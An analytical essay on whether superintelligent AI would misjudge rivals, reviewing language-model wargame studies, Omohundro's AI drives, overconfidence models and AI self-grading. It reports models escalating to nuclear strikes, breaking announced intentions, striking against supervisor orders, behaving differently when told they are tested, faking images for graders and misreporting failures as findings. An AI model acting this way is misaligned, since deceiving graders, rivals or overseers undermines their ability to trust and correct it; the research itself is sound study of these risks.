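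In a quarter of battles the weather favours A and the terrain favours B. Each side then gives itself a 70% chance of winning, so the estimates add up to 140%. Each side's real chance is 50%, so both are overconfident in exactly the cases where they cannot find a deal. Their overall records don't show this, because each side is underconfident by the same amount when both conditions favour it.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives a real example of calibrated forecasters doing badly when others disagree with them. Every model in the study was better calibrated than the prediction market, but betting on their forecasts lost money. Even GPT-5's forecasts, which did best, returned about 94 cents per dollar bet. A bet happens only when the model and the market differ, and a forecaster can be right on average but wrong in those cases, just as Alice's 4 was a good number until Bob agreed to bet.

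If only A can see the weather and only B can see the terrain, they disagree because of private information, and neither side misperceives anything. But suppose both sides can see the weather and the terrain, and each has a forecasting system that learned to use only one of them. Their shared evidence gives each side a 50% chance of winning, but each believes its own chance is 70%. Both have a misperception in the sense used here, although no test of either system's calibration over many battles would reveal it. So even a perfect calibration score could not establish the argument's fifth step, that a superintelligence holds no belief its evidence doesn't support.

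The two could fix the problem by exchanging estimates, if each knew how the other's system worked. On hearing that B gives itself 70%, A would infer that the terrain favours B and move to 50%, and B would do the same. *Do Your Own Research* suggests that they would most need to do this when the outcome is uncertain. Its forecasters converged when the outcome was obvious, because every competent one found the decisive evidence. When the market was undecided, each forecast depended on what evidence the forecaster had found and how it weighed that evidence. The outcome of a war between equals would probably be undecided in the same way.

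## Language models in simulated crises

In a crisis, unlike in a forecasting contest, each side has to forecast a rival that is also forecasting it. Researchers can study this by having language models play the leaders of hostile states. Many of these simulations escalate, sometimes to nuclear war. But a state can escalate without misjudging anyone, so its moves alone do not show whether misperception was the cause.

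### Eight countries run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

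They scored each country's actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. With no starting incident, the results were:

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear attacks, as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | none |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | none |
| GPT-4 before post-training | 19.1 | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |

Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-4 escalated less than half as much as the less capable GPT-3.5, but Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, which were also less capable than GPT-4, escalated even less.

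The study reports no forecasts of what other countries would do, but the private reasons the models wrote down give some clues. In one run GPT-3.5, playing Red, noted that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons and launched a full nuclear attack to remove the threat. If we take this at face value, it is a commitment problem, like that of a state that attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger. GPT-4 without post-training once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it", which involves no belief about a rival.

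### Forecasting the rival's next move

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded forecasts as well as moves. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

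1. It assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the rival's next move, with high, medium or low confidence.
3. It announced an intention and chose a move, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once. The program then shifted territory towards the side with the more severe move, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. The models chose from 30 moves, described in words. Payne gave each move a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and measured forecasting errors on this scale.

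| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Average underestimate of the rival | Within 50 points | 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A negative underestimate means that the model expected its rival to be more aggressive than it was.

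These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Conventional moves all score between 3 and 100, while nuclear ones score from 125 to 1,000, so a model that predicted formal protests (3) when its rival sent troops over the border (50) was still within 50 points. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts also came from the game against its own copy, which lasted 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Its forecasts could hardly have been 200 points too low in that game, but about 15% of those in its other games were.

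A model can underestimate its rival's moves on average without misjudging the rival. Suppose a rival launches a conventional assault (80) nine times out of ten and threatens to destroy cities (850) the tenth time. The best single prediction is the assault, which is right 90% of the time but 77 points too low on average. This could explain part of GPT-5.2's 43-point average underestimate. Payne's stronger evidence of misjudgment is that GPT-5.2 kept predicting restraint even as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Gemini's error is harder to explain this way, because severe moves were rare and a forecaster that always named the most likely move would seldom guess too high.

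GPT-5.2's misjudgments mostly did not lead it to fight. In the nine games without a deadline, it expected restraint, showed restraint and lost territory. Four of those games were against other models, and it lost all four.

### The strikes that rivals did not expect

The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 played these very differently. The average value of its moves rose from 78 to 200, and it won six of the eight it played.

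In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but made only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's threats were empty and predicted all-out conventional war on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a series of battlefield nuclear strikes (725), and a random accident built into the game escalated them to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear test as a demonstration (250). Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won.

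Both forecasts fitted the rival's record, but that record came from turns when there was still time to recover. A side about to lose at the deadline has a reason to change its behaviour and, like the chain store in its last town, no further use for its reputation. Gemini and Claude both had information about the deadline but gave it too little weight, so these were probably misperceptions.

In a third case, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, then predicted only a nuclear threat. We cannot tell whether it ignored the danger or thought a strike quite possible but less likely than a threat, because Payne asked for one predicted move and a rough level of confidence, not the probability of each move.

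In each of these games, the target, not the attacker, was mistaken. In the first two, GPT-5.2 correctly judged that it was losing and running out of time. A better forecast might have helped Gemini or Claude win, but they would still have had no deal to offer, because only one side could win.

### Broken announcements and accidents

Claude's moves were within 50 points of its announcements in 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's in 75% and Gemini's in 50%. Claude went further than it had announced in 18% of turns, GPT-5.2 in 10% and Gemini in 24%. In the remaining turns, the models did less than they had announced.

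Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, and 84% of its moves below 200 points matched its announcements. But 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points went beyond what it had announced. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust in order to exploit it, and notes that its rivals failed to adapt even though they could see its last five turns. But Payne sorts the turns by the move Claude made, which a rival could not know in advance. According to the paper's most detailed description of a turn, the rival also saw each announcement only on the next turn, together with the move. If so, a false announcement could affect Claude's reputation but could not mislead a rival about the move it accompanied.

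Accidents did more to mislead. Whenever a side made a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5–15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, and only that side knew when this had happened. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. The rivals took these moves as deliberate.

By Payne's percentages, about 106 moves went at least 50 points beyond what the model had announced, and accidents could explain up to 46 of them. A model that had already had an accident was ignoring evidence if it still attributed every surprise to its rival's character. An apology might not have helped much, though, since an aggressor would also call its attack an accident.

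### How the games ended

Every game had a winner, and nearly nine in ten ended in a knockout. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated less extreme moves by GPT-5.2.

Payne reports that 95% of games involved the use of battlefield nuclear weapons. This counts every move worth 450 points or more, including threats against cities as well as actual strikes. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, describes the 95% as threats. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing.

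### What caused the escalation?

The rules of Payne's games partly explain this. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the more severe move won territory. Fighting wore down both armies, but those losses did not count towards the result. Fearon's argument that rivals should prefer a deal depends on war destroying something both could have shared. These games had nothing to share, so two perfect forecasters would have had no reason to make peace.

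One scenario also gave each player a false warning that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike, along with a statement that whoever struck first would probably survive. A model that believed this had no misperception in the sense used here, because its evidence supported the belief. Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps, opened cautiously and eventually won. Gemini launched its all-out attack in this scenario on turn 4, after its opponent had issued final nuclear warnings for three turns.

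In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) test the effect of instructions more directly. They had AI players act for two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, and they did so again when Red got extra battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

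Even without such a goal, knowing when a game will end can be enough to break down cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models repeatedly play a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety threaten another. When the models knew which round was the last, cooperation always broke down, as backward induction predicts. This breakdown is a commitment problem. Messages between players reduced conflict, and adding more players increased it.

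The table gives the most plausible cause of each escalation for which there is enough information.

| Escalation | Most plausible cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 attacks a newly nuclear rival, in Rivera and colleagues | Commitment problem |
| GPT-5.2 strikes near a deadline when it is losing, in Payne | A gamble, under rules that made defeat the only alternative |
| Gemini starts an all-out war on turn 4, in Payne | The prompt's false warning, the advantage of striking first and the opponent's threats |
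| A model treats a rival's accident as deliberate, in Payne | False belief about the rival |
| Red uses nuclear weapons, in League and Dawson | A goal supplied by the prompt |

GPT-5.2's gamble made sense given its goal. If defeat is certain and all defeats count the same, any chance of winning is worth taking. GPT-5.2 did not state its odds, so nobody can check whether they were calibrated. The reasons models write down may also not be what drove their choices. Payne argues that they usually were, because each model wrote its assessment and forecast before it chose a move. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

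### Do more capable models misjudge their rivals less?

Payne's results do not show that newer models forecast their rivals better. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast best, and its version, dated May 2025, was the oldest of the three. But the models differed in more than age, since they came from different companies and Gemini 3 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. Each model also played itself only once and otherwise faced the other two, so its score depended partly on how predictable those two were. Payne lists a comparison between generations of models as future work.

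Other simulations mostly measure how willing models are to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and Kimi K2.6 most. A prompt that encouraged coercion raised Claude's escalation score only from 0.061 to 0.077, but roughly doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from 0.082 to 0.162. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not reduce this behaviour.

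A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, is closer to the question. It compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent. Payne's models did better at this. They described Claude as opportunistic and Gemini as erratic, which largely matched how the two played. This suggests progress since 2024, but the studies used different games and measures.

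### Objections to the simulations

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about every pattern. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them among the eight with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. The difference is probably real, but the deadline games also had more threatening storylines, and Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

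*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English.

Payne based the two states on the Cold War superpowers, and considers the objection that the descriptions of these states determined how the models behaved. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in each, and that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same descriptions. This shows that the descriptions did not fully determine the models' behaviour, but not that the models would have behaved the same way with other descriptions. League and Dawson's third game suggests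 that they might not have.

Models may also act differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 versions of a scenario. Adding a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings with it. Because the prompt stated whether the chance of success was high or low, the added sentence changed the models' willingness to fight rather than their forecasts. A model can therefore seem peaceful in a test without being better at judging its rivals.

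Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. But a model may still have recognised the situation as a game. If it did, it was right to think that nobody would die, and its nuclear strikes reveal little about what it would do in a real war. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, grants that nobody is giving nuclear codes to a chatbot. Payne thinks the study matters because such models are starting to support human strategists, and because deception and risk-taking that vary with the situation are a concern in other uses too. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne making a similar point.

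The model that decides what happens in the simulation is another source of error. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that it can cause escalation by itself, since the players respond to its descriptions as facts. In Rivera and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 decided the outcomes in every run, whichever model was playing the countries. Matlin thinks open-ended wargames should be used for now to expose the weaknesses of AI agents, not to guide policy. League and Dawson want larger experiments that vary one thing at a time. To separate false beliefs from gambles, such experiments would also have to ask each model to estimate the probability of each of its rival's possible moves, not only to predict one.

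## An agent that corrects its own biases

The models in Payne's games could not change how they read their rivals, so a model that mistook an accident for a threat was liable to do it again. A system that can rewrite its own software might look for and remove such errors. A superintelligence could then become an accurate judge of its rivals even if its developers never trained it to be one. This would give the third step of the argument about superintelligences some support besides a definition.

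### Why a system would want to be accurate

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, it goes roughly like this:

1. A system with almost any goal gains by improving its own software, because the improvement helps with everything it does afterwards.
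2. Some flaws make a system lose resources without getting anything it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up time and fuel driving in circles.
3. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it acts as though it maximises expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule.
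4. Competitors and natural selection punish only the flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can examine its own design can look for every possible flaw, and it has a reason to remove them all if that isn't too expensive.

Later versions of the argument give different reasons to expect rational agents. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argues that military and economic competition will lead designers to build approximately rational systems from the start. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a related argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

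A system also loses by holding false beliefs. In the gamble over B's costs of fighting, A lost an average of 0.05 of the stake because it thought half of its possible rivals had high costs, when only 30% did. Correcting the belief would gain A that much on average in every such crisis, whatever A wants the stake for.

This reasoning would rid a system of misperceptions only if the system can detect its errors, if correcting them is worth the effort, and if accurate beliefs always serve it better than false ones.

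### Consistent but wrong

The threat of exploitation does less to make beliefs accurate than it seems to. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the same threat to argue against circular preferences, but points out that this argument doesn't favour any particular order of preferences. Someone who likes mushroom pizza best and someone who likes it least can both be consistent.

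An agent's beliefs can also be consistent but biased. Suppose the evidence gives A and B even odds of winning a war, but A puts its own chance at 65% and B's at 35%. Those numbers add up to one, so nobody can construct a set of bets on which A is sure to lose. A would still lose money on average to a better-informed bettor, because it would pay up to 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A wins and is worth only 50 cents. But the need to avoid sure losses gives A no reason to look for this error, and A can't find it by checking whether its beliefs are consistent.

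A would have to suspect its own methods to see any value in auditing them. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that 55% of its possible rivals have high costs, and a 20% chance that a flaw in its methods has misled it and only 30% do. Its overall estimate is 50%, so it demands 0.9 of the stake. An audit that reveals whether the flaw exists would change A's demand only if it found the flaw, and A would then gain 0.05 of the stake. The audit is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the stake. If A considered the flaw impossible, it would place no value on the audit, even if the flaw existed.

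If the audit reduced A's payoff by 0.02, A would do better to live with the risk of a bias. Omohundro seems to have accepted this. A later set of slides, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), includes the line "Full rationality is too expensive" and concludes that real systems must often be irrational, though not arbitrarily so. This fits the war model with 3,000 yes-or-no questions, where A and B both wanted to remove the bias in their shortcuts but the calculation was too large for them.

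Omohundro's critics also question whether every system would begin this process. An online essay, *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, objects that the argument assumes an AI already rational enough to want to become more rational, which may not be true of every learning algorithm. Another, *Why will an AGI be rational?*, compares self-improvement to a process that can settle at different stable points, some of them irrational, depending on where it starts. Its author still expects most self-modifying systems to become rational unless someone designs them not to. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, observes that people do not often try to become more rational, and that some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures. A reader replied that such people may be making the best of constraints that hardly any AI would face.

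### When a false belief pays

The premise that accuracy always benefits an agent fails in a simple case. Suppose A would win a war half the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 of the stake. Both sides then prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the stake to war, and we can assume they settle at the midpoint, 0.5.

Suppose A firmly believes that its chance of winning is 0.65, and B can see this. A refuses anything below 0.55. B, whose estimate is still accurate, would rather concede up to 0.6 than fight. They settle at 0.575, so A gains 0.075 from its mistake. But if B makes the same mistake about its own chances, it will concede at most 0.45 to A, and there is no deal. The payoffs below use the true odds, with A's listed first.

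| | B is accurate | B believes its own chance is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| A is accurate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.425, 0.575 |
| A believes its own chance is 0.65 | 0.575, 0.425 | war: 0.4, 0.4 |

This is the game of Chicken again, except that the two sides differ in what they believe instead of what they demand. An agent does better to be overconfident against an accurate rival and accurate against an overconfident one. If some process kept copying whichever type was doing better, the population would settle at 75% overconfident. About 56% of encounters would then end in war, and both types would get an average payoff of 0.44, less than the 0.5 they would get if everyone were accurate.

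If both sides overrate their chances by only 0.1, they still make peace, but the bargaining range shrinks to a single point, an even split. Two accurate sides will not stay accurate, though, because each can gain by becoming slightly overconfident as long as their combined bias does not exceed 0.2. Once it reaches 0.2, any more overconfidence on either side causes a war.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that being known as rational can be a handicap in a conflict, because it is hard to threaten someone who will not listen to reason. Nixon only pretended to be irrational, whereas this A really believes what it appears to believe. Its belief is a misperception in the sense used here, because its evidence supports 0.5. If A adopted the belief deliberately, it did so because it understood the situation well, so greater intelligence does not guarantee that a system's beliefs match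 its evidence.

The example reflects a general result. In *What to maximize if you must* (2007), the economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, a player benefits from acting on a version of its real payoffs that is distorted to some degree, because the distortion changes how opponents behave. Overconfidence is such a distortion, because an A that overrates its chance of winning by 0.15 bargains exactly like an accurate A that overvalues war by 0.15.

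According to a working-paper version of *What to Maximize If You Must*, a population does not converge on players who maximise their real payoffs when agents with higher real payoffs multiply at the expense of the rest. This can be true even when opponents observe each other's preferences imperfectly. Economists often defend the assumption that people maximise their payoffs by saying that evolution or competition would eliminate those who don't, and the paper rejects this defence. The theorem shows that some distortion helps, but not that it must be large, so it is compatible with a population whose biases are too small to cause wars.

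### Overconfidence that nobody can see

A's false belief helped because B saw it and gave way, but overconfidence can help even if rivals don't know about it. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler showed this in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2011). In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each individual knows its own strength but overestimates or underestimates the other's by ε, with equal probability. It claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. Overconfident individuals add something to their own strength before comparing.

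When r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one in which everybody overrates their own strength by exactly ε. A simplified calculation shows where the 1.5 comes from. Suppose that everyone else is already overconfident by ε. An overconfident A and an unbiased A then behave differently in two situations:

- A is stronger than its rival by less than ε. An unbiased A overestimates the rival half the time and walks away from a prize it would have won. An overconfident A always claims it. The rival contests the claim half the time, so the claim is worth r − c/2 on average, and overconfidence gains A half of that.
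- A is weaker than its rival by between ε and 2ε. An unbiased A never claims. An overconfident A claims half the time, always meets resistance, and loses c. On average overconfidence costs it c/2.

If the two situations are equally common, overconfidence does better when r − c/2 is greater than c, that is, when r is greater than 1.5c.

The result reverses when the prize is worth less than a third of the harm from fighting, and the stable population is then underconfident. When this ratio of prize to harm is between 1/3 and 1.5, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population is also stable if the errors about rivals are small enough. In a more realistic version of the model, where errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence takes over once the ratio exceeds about 0.7. If winning a fight does only a fifth as much harm as losing one, that threshold falls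 to 0.45. An unbiased population is stable in this version only at one exact ratio.

Johnson and Fowler also find that the best amount of bias grows with uncertainty about the opponent. They expect people to be most overconfident about unfamiliar rivals and new technologies, if the prize is large enough. A first war between two superintelligences would meet these conditions.

The individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model, however, follow a fixed rule. They claim the resource when they think they are stronger, and they cannot propose a split. An unbiased individual that knew the value of the resource, the cost of conflict and the size of its own errors could work out that it should claim in some contests where it seems slightly weaker, because its rival may not claim. It would get the benefit of overconfidence without any false belief. Johnson and Fowler similarly describe the bias as a shortcut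 to the behaviour that a more demanding calculation would produce. The shortcut is useful to animals and busy people, but a superintelligence could do the calculation.

### Changing goals instead of beliefs

A system can also get the advantage of A's false belief by changing its own goals. Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems will generally protect their goals from change, but he made an exception that he credited to Carl Shulman. A system might add a desire for revenge and show its rivals that it has done so, to deter them from attacking.

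Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They argue that a system might instead rewrite its goals to bargain better, in ways that depend on its intelligence. In their example, two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one has altered itself to find anything less than $80 unbearable, the other will probably give it $80. If both have done this, they get nothing.

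They think a system would normally make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. A system far stronger than all the others has no reason to do so. If many equally advanced systems competed for the resources they need to survive, each would give up more and more of its original goals to influence its neighbours, until almost none of those goals remained.

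A system that rewrites its goals in this way can still judge the odds correctly. If two such systems fight over $100, each knows exactly what the other will do and why. They fight because they made incompatible commitments, as when both demand 0.6, and neither has misperceived anything. Changing a goal also has an advantage over adopting a false belief, because a commitment can contain exceptions. A could commit to refuse anything below 0.55 unless B has made the same commitment with the same exception, in which case A would split evenly with B. If A instead believed its chance of winning was 0.65, it would refuse an even split from anybody. It would also use the inflated estimate in every other decision that depends on its strength, such as how much to spend on defences.

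So a system that chose its biases would seldom have a good reason to choose a false belief. But a system could also acquire one without anybody choosing it. If developers trained negotiating systems against each other and kept the ones that got the best terms, they might unknowingly select for overconfidence, since the training would reward results and not accurate estimates. Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence to spread through trial and error, imitation and learning as well as through genes.

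Rivals could also doubt that the bias is real. Suppose B makes A a single offer. An accurate A accepts 0.4, while an A that really believes its chance of winning is 0.65 accepts 0.55. A appears to hold that belief, and B thinks A is sincere with probability g. If B offers 0.55, it keeps 0.45 for certain. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is bluffing, but when A is sincere they fight and B gets 0.4, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2g. B should therefore offer 0.55 only if g is above 75%.

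Miller and colleagues expect rivals to be suspicious when a system appears to have changed, because it is better off appearing to change than really changing. Rivals will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might not last, because a system could hide a program that later restores its old goals. The same doubts would apply to beliefs. But if A sincerely holds a false belief, knowing that it is false does not help B, because A will fight as readily as if it had good reasons.

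B's best defence is to make sure that rivals gain nothing from such beliefs. Suppose B were known to treat every rival as though its beliefs were accurate, offering 0.5 and fighting if the rival refused. An overconfident A would then end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5, so nobody would gain by becoming overconfident. When B does meet such an A, it loses little by following this policy, since it gets 0.4 from the war instead of the 0.425 it would have kept by giving way. But B would have to bind itself to the policy before it met A, and A would have to know about the policy before it formed its belief.

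### Marking its own work

An agent that gains nothing from false beliefs still has to find the ones it holds, using the same judgment that produced them. Current AI models have trouble doing this.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers too strictly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI system assessing a rival could similarly mistake a fault in its own sensors for a weakness in the rival.

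In November the group published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), which reports tests of six newer models. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model that makes mistakes in its work might also miss them when it checks that work.

AI graders can also misjudge newer models. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a set of 240 real freelance projects, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept each AI system's work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace those graders with an AI grader calibrated on older models. When applied to newer models, the AI grader overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a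 half. Human graders had accepted 6.3% and 8.3% of their projects, respectively.

The automated grader did rank the models in roughly the right order, which is enough for choosing the better of two models but not for bargaining. Two states can agree that A is stronger and still fight if A thinks it would win 90% of the time and B thinks A would win 60% of the time.

The grader failed because judging the work took the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D file could tell they were fake. A system that repeatedly improves itself faces this problem at every step, because it has to judge each new version with methods it tested on earlier ones.

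An invented example shows how such a process can go wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good work and 60% of bad work, and half of the present system's work is good, so the grader accepts 75% of it. One candidate successor does good work 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 78% of its work. Another does no better work than the present system but makes bad work look good more often, so the grader accepts 80% of its bad work and 85% of its work overall. The grader therefore chooses the second candidate. If the system repeats the process, it gets better at convincing itself that its bad work is good.

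Checking can still help. The agents in the Remote Labor Index worked with a separate AI critic, which opened each finished file, compared it with the client's instructions and sent the work back if it found problems. The Center for AI Safety thinks this turned extra spending into better work. But a critic like this misses the errors it shares with the worker.

The strongest reply to all this evidence is that outside feedback corrects errors that a system cannot find by itself, as it did when Epoch's staff and the human graders corrected the models. A superintelligence could compare its forecasts with what happened, and would notice a large bias fairly soon. If it believed it would win 65% of some kind of contest and won only half, about 45 contests would normally be enough to reveal the error. It could learn this without fighting wars, as long as the smaller contests resembled them.

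An agent can't correct a bias this way if the bias makes rivals concede, because the concessions prevent the fights that would reveal it. In the example, when A believed its chance of winning was 0.65, it got 0.575 of the stake without fighting. As long as its rivals are accurate and keep conceding, A gets good settlements but no evidence about how its wars would go. It might even take the concessions as a sign that its rivals agree about its strength. The first equally overconfident rival would refuse to concede, and A would discover its mistake by fighting.
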